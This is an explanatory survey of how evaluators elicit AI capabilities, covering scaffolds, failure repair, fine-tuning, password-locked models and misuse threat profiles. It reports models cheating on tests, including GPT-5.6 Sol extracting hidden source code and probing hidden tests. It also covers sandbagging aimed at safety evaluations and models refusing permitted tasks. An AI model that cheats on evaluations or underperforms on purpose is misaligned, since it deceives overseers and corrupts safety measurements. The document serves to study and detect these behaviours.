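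The researchers tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to achieve once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. Performance was easier to lower, since two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than the group's basic one with the same model. The group may have overestimated the gain from OpenAI's training, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also have underestimated the gain from its own work, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many obvious techniques untried.

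Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements in a common unit. They reviewed techniques of five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each technique they estimated the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

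> compute-equivalent gain = C₂ / C₁

Here C₁ is the compute used to train the model, and C₂ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. If a model with a web browser matches a browserless model trained with ten times as much compute, the browser's gain is 10.

The usual summary of their estimates is the range of 5 to 20 that the AI Security Institute cites, but this range is a poor correction factor for scores from current models. The gain depends on the starting point, as the GPT-4 experiment showed, and many current models already have some 2023 techniques built in, such as step-by-step reasoning.

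### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

Evaluators cannot try every setup, so they need a way to judge which failures better elicitation would remove. In March 2024, METR published guidelines that base this judgement on transcripts of the runs.

METR suggests using its public tasks as a development set for improving the agent and its unpublished tasks as a test set for the final score. The evaluator gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, runs it on the development tasks, and reads the transcripts to find out why it failed. The evaluator then sorts each failure into one of three categories.

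| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Repair it |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or try to fix the cause during development and count any that remain as failures |

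A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. The failure should recur in the same way, and an attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot it. One example is a model that always assumes a human will finish the job. A real failure has no obvious fix, though the evaluator must still try to reduce such failures on the development tasks. A trade-off has an easy fix for the current task that could hurt performance on others. For example, an overcareful model told to check less may finish on time but miss errors in other tasks.

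Evaluators work on the development tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure and either every other major type of failure or the five most important causes. They then run the agent on the test tasks, repair the failures that qualify and leave the rest. They must explain in writing every run that still counts as failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the result. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

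The group called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure are distinct.

The choice of which failures to repair can greatly change a model's score. In an invented example, a model solves 20 of 50 test tasks. Of its 30 failures, 12 are spurious, 6 are trade-offs and 12 are real. The evaluator repairs the 12 spurious failures and reruns those tasks, and the model solves 7 of them, which raises its total to 27. After a similar repair, it solves 4 of the 6 trade-off tasks, which raises its total to 31.

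| Treatment of failures | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Repair spurious failures and run those tasks again | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Repair trade-offs as well and run those tasks again | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Count spurious failures as successes without another run | 32 of 50 | 64% |

The guidelines permit all three kinds of repair, so an evaluator could follow them and report anything from 54% to 64%. The last method takes the least effort and is the least accurate. The model could not solve five of the tasks this method counts as solved, even after the repair, because a run with a trivial fault can still end in a wrong answer once the fault is fixed. An evaluator who counts repaired runs as successes should at least rerun a sample of them to see how often this happens.

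### Reading transcripts in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators still work in broadly this way, but with more formal rules and more automation. Under the elicitation checklist that the AI Security Institute introduced in July 2025, researchers have to establish a baseline score, run a small pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They also have to look for egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try all the prompting techniques that might help. The institute's teams also report failed experiments so that colleagues do not repeat them.

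In October 2025, the institute published the transcript study that describes its ReAct agent. The study covered nine models from two developers. Each model had attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. Researchers read a sample of them, then used keyword searches and a language model to look for the same problems on a larger scale.

One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It entered apologies into the submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The score alone would have made it look as if the model had tried every task and failed.

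Three other models from the same developer included a tool call in fewer than three-quarters of their messages. They often declared a task impossible or told the user what to do next. A model from the other developer gave up and wrote a long farewell to "My dearest friend". Two reasoning models hardly reasoned, although the institute had set their reasoning effort to high.

The 2024 guidelines class giving up with tokens left as a spurious failure. But a model may also give up because it has run out of useful ideas, in which case prompting it to continue will only make the failed run longer. UK AISI therefore does not claim that repairs would have raised the scores, though it thinks the model that kept refusing might have done much better. The scan of ten unsolved tasks found that the newest model from each developer hardly ever gave up. Such checks are fairly cheap. Using a language model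 to search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30.

The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading transcripts and comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large difference may mean that the hosting company is running a degraded version of the model. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, it read the transcripts of tasks on which the two products did much worse. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break, so METR rescored those runs.

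Developers can also save outside evaluators some of this work. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a setup guide for its Codex scaffold, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. An evaluator can use the chain of thought to see whether a model misunderstood the task or understood it but chose an unwise approach, which may not be clear from the tool calls alone.

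### Repairs and scaffolds that raise a score too far

Reading only the failed runs biases the score upward, because every correction then raises it. A faulty scoring program can also accept wrong answers, which people will notice only if they read the successful runs too.

Repairing a failed run can give the model part of the answer. In the sales example, telling the model that some entries in the file are words instead of numbers would remove the error, but finding that out was part of the task. Telling it to write the answer as the name of a month is a fair repair because this doesn't help with the sales figures. Evaluators can usefully check whether they could have written the correction into the instructions for every task without knowing any of the solutions. It is especially easy to give away a hint when continuing a run from the point where it failed, which the guidelines allow.

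Rerunning failed tasks can also give the model an unfair second chance. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, two attempts raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 51%. The second attempt is fair if a crash made success impossible the first time, but not if the fault was minor and the model was going to fail anyway. Applying the repair to the whole test set and rerunning every task avoids the problem, but takes more time and compute.

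A scaffold can fit the development tasks too closely. If those tasks all involve files of sales data, an instruction to check for missing values first will help with them but may waste tokens on other tasks. METR treats a development score well above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. It then suggests trying a less specialised agent on the test tasks to see whether the tailoring is doing harm. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that the specialised scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard might not work as well on other tasks.

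A model may also have memorised a task's solution from its training data. The guidelines deliberately require strong evidence of this before a task is excluded. An unusually good score is not enough, because it may reflect a genuine ability. Better evidence would be long passages copied from a published solution, or a high score from a model that shows little understanding of the problem. Another sign is a complete working program written in one go on a task that normally takes several rounds of testing. If the evidence is strong enough, the evaluator removes the task and recalculates the score from the others.

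The guidelines are also stricter about correcting suspicious successes than about repairing failures. An evaluator may alter and rerun a successful task only if there is a clear bug, or if a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier. The group worried that a developer could hide a dangerous ability by declaring successes invalid. This difference makes sense for a safety test, where missing an ability is worse than overstating one, but it makes the result more likely to be too high. A company choosing a model to buy would want equally strict rules for successes and failures.

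### How cheating changed one score from 11 hours to 270

Tools give a model new ways to get a high score without doing the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own transcripts and found models that had obtained solutions or exploited the scoring system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends turning off internet access when a task does not need it and using language models to scan for cheating. When a task does need the internet, evaluators have to rely more on the scans.

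METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another case, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

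The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon varied enormously with how the researchers counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the group's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none reported |

Each method of scoring runs in which the model cheated makes a different assumption about what it would have done without cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, gets 20 right by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. The share it could have solved honestly is somewhere between 50% and 70%, since it might have solved some of the 20 without cheating.

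Discarding the 20 runs gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, but this assumes that the discarded tasks were no harder than the others. If a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, discarding those runs overstates its ability. With GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left the researchers with no data for several of their most informative long tasks, which explains the extremely wide interval.

The choice also affects the model's rank. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both, but that is well beyond the range in which the researchers trust their tasks.

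METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, it still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems at software and research tasks. That may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's figures. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer rules might recover some of the missing data, although a model that knowingly breaks rules might ignore those too.

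### Whether short access is enough

METR hoped that a small, experienced team with its equipment already set up could complete the repair procedure within a month, but outside evaluators do not always get that long.

METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024 and found that neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do, because it had access for about ten days, a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Critics argued that such tests cannot serve as a warning of dangerous abilities if evaluators need weeks to get a new model working properly.

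Some evidence suggests that a shorter period can be enough. In the GPT-4 experiment, months of scaffold development produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The 2026 comparison likewise found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over the group's standard scaffolds. An evaluator who already has a good scaffold may therefore lose little by using it on the next model. METR proposes a safety margin to cover what the evaluation misses, so that precautions begin at a score below the dangerous level.

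These results are consistent with each other if evaluators need more time for models that differ more from their predecessors. The o1 models were among the first reasoning models, and METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview. By the time METR tested GPT-5, Triframe was ready. A safety margin based on GPT-4 could have been too small for o1-preview, and an evaluator can't know in advance which new model will need a different approach. Short access is therefore riskiest with a new kind of model, when an early warning would be most useful.

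Some limits on evaluators would remain even with more time. An evaluator who can use a model only through the developer's online service cannot try the fine-tuning that access to the weights (the model's parameters) would allow. Developers may also restrict what evaluators publish. OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before release and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

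Testing can also continue after release, when there is more time. UK AISI proposes running new tests whenever a developer adds tools to a model or outside researchers find better ways to use it. If the model is available only through an online service, the developer could still restrict access after a bad result. A developer can't withdraw published weights from people who have already downloaded them, so elicitation needs to happen before the weights are published.

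## Fine-tuning and abilities that prompting does not reveal

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can train it a little further and test it again. In some experiments, training on one example raised a model from the level of a much weaker model to nearly its full ability, which no ordinary prompt had done.

### How a prompt can miss an ability

A language model writes what its training makes likely in a given context, which may not be the best answer it can give. Some early models, for instance, gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also refuse to answer, or it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

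Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), propose that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested. Fine-tuning on examples raises the same difficulty, since a model that improves may have revealed an ability it already had or learned a new one.

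### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The number of training examples a model needs can help distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two can produce the same zero-shot score. A model that can already add may need only one training example to learn which kind of reply the evaluator wants, just as one solved example in a prompt can identify the task. A model that can't add needs many more because it has to learn arithmetic.

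Their measure of how much a model learns is the *excess description length* (EDL). The evaluator gives the model the training examples one at a time and, before training on each one, records the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. This number is the answer's surprise, in bits. After training, the evaluator measures the average surprise on new examples.

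> EDL = the sum, over all training examples, of (surprise before training on the example − average surprise on new examples after training)

Suppose two models both start at 3 bits of surprise per answer and finish at 0.5. The first drops to 0.5 right after the first example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its surprise averages 1.25 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. The second model had to take in 500 times as much information to reach the same level.

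If the training answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, since memorising them doesn't help with new questions. A positive value shows that the model learned something general, though this could be just the answer format, which models tend to learn first. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a similar level of performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the number of parameters that training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands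 to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters could hardly store a complex new skill. But pretrained models often fail to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format.

Transfer is further evidence. If training on algebra problems raises a model's geometry score as much as training on geometry would, the examples probably didn't teach it geometry.

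An evaluator can also give the same training to a control model that never learned the subject. Suppose training on ten examples raises the tested model's score from 20% to 60%. If the control rises from 20% to 58%, the examples probably taught both models something, such as the answer format, and the gain is poor evidence of a hidden ability. If the control reaches only 22%, the tested model probably already had most of the ability.

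### Models trained to hide an ability

An evaluator seldom knows a model's true ability, and so can't tell how much of it a method has recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the researchers tried to reach it without using the password. Later studies report the result as a recovery rate:

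> recovery = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score to 50% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

The researchers locked four abilities in open models with about 7 billion parameters: writing code, solving mathematics problems from MATH, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. For explaining faults, training on reference explanations left the score well below the ceiling, however many the researchers used, but training on the strong model's own answers brought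 it very close.

Poor demonstrations limited the recovery. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their ceiling, even with hundreds of examples.

Training on one field usually unlocked abilities in the others too. On MATH, for example, demonstrations from a single category worked about as well as demonstrations from all of them, even when each category had its own password. Training on a field in which the model's abilities had not been locked did little to unlock the others.

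Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance on the two code tasks, provided that the locked model still succeeded occasionally. On MATH, a model locked to imitate a very weak one got so few problems right that there was little to reward. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts averages less than one success in a round of 640. Few-shot prompts did not help, even with a MATH model that had no special training to resist them.

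### Later comparisons of recovery methods

In 2025, *The Elicitation Game*, a larger comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, tested prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

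Le and colleagues argue that steering had failed because it moved the activations by the wrong amount. In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a direction along which the activations were at −28 when the model hid its ability and at +68 when it didn't. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way from −28 to +68, then jumped. Setting the value to 0 recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap. Setting it to its unlocked level at a few selected layers recovered 94 to 101% of the gap across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered about as much.

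They repeated the test on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Recovery was 99% and 94% on two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. A practical drawback is that the method needs examples of the model's activations while it answers honestly. In the tests on locked models, they got these by using the password. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding abilities has no password and would have to obtain a few honest answers some other way.

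Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared few-shot prompts with several kinds of training in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They first instructed four models to underperform, or "sandbag". The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU when unmodified, with five solved examples in its prompt, and after two kinds of training. One is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The other, in the last column, is the researchers' own method, which trains only the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose links to related heads weaken most when the model sandbags.

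| Model told to underperform | Unmodified | Five examples | LoRA fine-tuning | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than any training for Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B worse. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B averaged 63.6% over five trials, with a spread of ±19 points, so a single poor run would have been weak evidence.

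On two password-locked Mistral models, five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues had found. The examples gave accuracies of 57.8% and 51.4%, while LoRA reached 39.2% and 21.5%, and full fine-tuning did worse still. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because of the choice of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from MMLU, but Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Training outside the locked subject had also done little in the 2024 experiments. The success of the five examples is harder to explain, and may depend on which prompts each model was locked against.

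Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested recovery under more realistic conditions. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which sandbagged while the others only had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had to determine which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. After 80 more hours, during which it was allowed to train them, it had classified two correctly.

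Training was much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a gain did not prove that a model had been. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging was again ineffective. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the same kind of task they plan to test. The evidence supports this advice, at least when good demonstrations are available, and the advice applies whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

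### Artificial and natural hiding

All these models hid their abilities because researchers had told or trained them to. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial cases because they knew of only a few natural ones, and they list several ways the two might differ. A locked model can follow a simple rule about a password, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models directly on the strong behaviour, which probably made it easier to elicit. And the locked models had learned their weak answers from a model that was attempting the task, so they sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes.

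Two experiments partly tested these doubts. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock already in place, using a toy task in which the model applies a series of functions to four numbers. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked after training, though the total was still small.

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-1.5B answer wrongly whenever the prompt hinted that it was being evaluated. They varied the wording of the hint so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed password. The model scored 85% without a hint and 4% with one, and their method recovered 99% of the gap. However, the direction that recovered abilities hidden by one kind of training did not work for another kind, and neither did the direction for models that were only told to underperform. A method tuned on artificial cases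 may therefore miss cases that arise naturally.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. A model that reasons about its strategy could reveal the sandbagging in its chain of thought, but it could also adapt to the attempt to unlock it. The experiments show that a little training on good demonstrations often undoes a simple password lock in a model of up to 70 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence about a capable model that decides for itself when to underperform.

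### Refusals and helpful-only models

Current models more often withhold an ability openly, by refusing to answer. Most scoring programs count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30%, but it might have gotten anywhere from 30 to 90 questions right if it had attempted them all.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. That score shows what someone gets by typing in the questions, not what the model knows. A version trained further in biology scored above human experts on the same test.

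Evaluators who want to measure knowledge or skill therefore prefer a *helpful-only model*, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers keep these versions in-house or lend them to selected evaluators. Wallace and colleagues also used a helpful-only version of o3, another OpenAI model, to approximate what a determined misuser might extract from the public version. This probably overstates what most users could get, but that is acceptable for an upper estimate.

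A helpful-only model can still underperform. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes underperformance that shows up across many requests from underperformance that affects only a few. Developers are likely to remove a general reluctance to help with dangerous tasks, because they will see it while training the helpful-only version. Sandbagging aimed only at the most important safety tests could survive, because that training may never affect it. In that case, evaluators also need to fine-tune the helpful-only model on the task they are testing, because prompting it isn't enough.

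The post's author thought models at the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. But in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues noted that leading models could already recognise some tests and imitate weaker systems, although basic monitoring would probably still catch them sandbagging.

### Can fine-tuning set an upper limit?

If evaluators train a model as hard as they can for a dangerous task and it still does badly, misusers with less skill, data and money will probably not do better. Redwood Research calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are fewer and probably less skilled. The argument works only for misusers with less labour and skill than the evaluators, so poor results at a small institute would not show that a large state programme would also fail.

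The limit also goes out of date, because after a model's release the research community will keep finding better ways to train and use it that the evaluators did not try. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but if the weights are already public, a bad result comes too late to withdraw them.

Most of the post is about the harder question of whether the model itself could perform better in real use than in the test. Fine-tuning rules this out only if a model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

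The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, and colluding with other models is one of the five test tasks. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training never penalises it for doing so. A model might also notice that it didn't write a demonstration. It could then imitate the human text during training and go back to underperforming when it writes for itself.

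The second condition depends on the quality of the demonstrations. The Llama-7B results suggest that a model gains nothing from imitating people who are worse at the task than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues criticize Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 on these grounds, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Even expert demonstrations may show the wrong strategy for a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might lose an approach that suits it better. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own approach, but a sandbagging model could avoid trying promising approaches, so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model really attempts them.

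The third condition can fail because training is inefficient. Expert demonstrations of a dangerous task are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model underperforms only rarely, correcting it hardly improves the training score, so training may not remove the underperformance. Training may also be unable to elicit some abilities. A model that learns on the job for a month may gain skills that nobody knows how to train for directly.

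Redwood Research worries more about these "more boring failures" than about a model deliberately interfering with its own training. Nearly all of them could leave the score after fine-tuning below the model's true ability. That score is therefore still a lower bound on the elicited maximum, though usually a much better one than prompting gives. It is an upper limit only on what misusers clearly weaker than the evaluators could elicit, and only until methods improve.

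### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI made an argument of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a misuser who had technical expertise, good specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took on this role and used OpenAI's training system to make versions of the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release these versions.

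They then compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Voting over several answers to each multiple-choice question did not help.

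On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web browsing. In cybersecurity it also fell short of o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

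OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what misusers could already get. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what a misuser could get from those models and, if anything, overstates the risk added by gpt-oss.

The case for an upper limit is fairly strong because few misusers could match OpenAI's staff and equipment. The limit is less reliable as a forecast, since better training methods or tools that did not exist in 2025 could make the same weights more capable. Most of the biology tests also used harmless substitutes for the real task, such as troubleshooting ordinary experiments, so even perfectly measured scores would not show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

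## Matching the setup to the person who would use the model

In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined a misuser who had a million dollars for computing and knew how to train a model. Most people who use a model type into a chat window or run a program that somebody else wrote. To find out what one of these people could get from a model, an evaluator has to base the test setup on a description of that person.

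### From a person to a setup

The UK's AI Security Institute sees several differences between misusers, and each affects the setup differently. Skill at elicitation determines which prompts, scaffolds and training methods they can use. Subject knowledge helps them write a precise request and judge whether the reply is right. Computing resources determine how many attempts they can make and whether they can use methods such as running several copies of a model together.

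A misuser's aim matters too. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends writing a *threat profile* before training a model. The profile names the harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would result. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a state might use automated searches for software flaws differently.

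The table gives an evaluation setup for each of four kinds of user. The entries are plausible starting points, not survey results, and real people will often fall somewhere between these kinds.

| | Ordinary user | Low-skill misuser | Skilled individual | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Short questions | Short requests that may reveal the purpose, or prompts copied from others | Detailed technical requests, one step at a time | Prompts tuned on practice tasks |
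| Turns | A few | A few in a chat, hundreds with an agent | Dozens to hundreds | Thousands, mostly automated |
| Judging answers | By whether they sound right | Only if the result is obvious | Well, within their own field | Specialists and automatic checks |
| Tools | Whatever the product includes | The same, or a ready-made agent | An agent with added tools | A custom scaffold |
| Tokens per task | Thousands | Thousands in a chat, millions with an agent | Millions | Hundreds of millions |
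| Access to weights | None needed | Open models that others have modified | Can fine-tune smaller open models | Can fine-tune large open models |
| Safeguards | All, though they rarely matter | All, except on modified open models | Avoids some by careful wording | Few or none on open models |

### What reported misuse looks like

Developers' reports of misuse are the most direct evidence of the setups misusers choose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, reviewed reports that OpenAI and Google had published up to January 2025. The attackers described in these reports mostly used AI assistants through the standard chat interface. They asked technical questions, researched victims, wrote phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money), and got help with basic scripts and debugging.

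Some of the attackers in Google's report belonged to the most capable kind of hacking group, which states often back. So a well-funded group doesn't always use the most elaborate setup it can afford. It may ask a chatbot small questions all day and build a custom scaffold for one important job. The group's representative score averages over both uses, but the custom scaffold matters more for how much harm the group could do.

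A developer sees only the misuse that it detects on its own service, so these reports probably overrepresent careless users and leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model. The reports are good evidence that attackers used chat in 2024, but they are too old to be more than weak evidence of how a misuser works in late 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that building an agent often still took a custom scaffold and great skill, but products such as Claude Code and Codex now supply the scaffold.

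### The 2025 critique of cyber evaluations

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, argued that tests of cyber ability had little to do with this kind of misuse. Some tests gave a model hacking puzzles to solve alone. Others checked whether it would refuse blunt requests that no real attacker would write. Still others used plausible requests but had no way to check whether the answers were right.

They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each request had one version that revealed the harmful purpose and a neutral version with the technical details a real user would include. They ran every request five times on three models. A program graded the answers to the neutral version by looking for expected phrases or by running the model's code in an isolated environment. For comparison, they measured how often the models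 complied with requests from two existing test sets, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2.

| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval 2 | Complied: purpose revealed | Complied: neutral version | Correct: neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly all of the HarmBench requests but only 7% of the neutral ones, so realistic testing made its safeguards look much worse. A developer who tested it only on HarmBench would have missed this. Stricter refusals would not easily fix the low refusal rate, because most of the neutral requests also have legitimate uses and some were not harmful at all.

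A model with an accuracy of about 50% is far more useful to someone who can recognise its mistakes. Suppose a plan needs five correct answers, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of getting all five right, while someone who notices each mistake and asks again may well complete the plan.

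Lukošiūtė and Swanda then asked how many attackers would adopt this kind of help and how much harm it would add. In their framework, attackers adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little expertise or gets past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before. They judged that chat assistance made attackers somewhat faster but did not cut costs much and still required technical knowledge. They therefore rated the risk moderate, even though the models had complied with more than 90% of the neutral requests.

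The experiment is small, and the risk rating is based on reasoning, since nobody observed attackers using the answers. But it's still true that you can't tell from a score alone how much risk a model adds. The rating applies to chat assistance from models that are now old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more about an accurate open model without safety training, or about readily available tools that automated part of a ransomware attack. Claude Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's simulated company network don't fully meet either condition, since the model is not open and the network had no defenders, but they are much closer to automation than to answering questions in a chat.

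### One model, four users

An invented example shows how far apart the four users' results can be. A model attempts 100 computing tasks, each with one right result. The ordinary user is a student on a computer security course who has innocent reasons to try them, while the others want to use the results to cause harm. Three factors decide how many tasks each person solves:

> tasks solved = 100 × (share not refused) × (share of those where the model produces a right answer) × (share of those where the user picks it out)

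| User and setup | Not refused | Right answer produced | Right answer picked out | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, chat | 95% | 40% | 100% | 38 |
| Low-skill misuser, chat | 50% | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| Low-skill misuser, ready-made agent | 50% | 70% | 100% | 35 |
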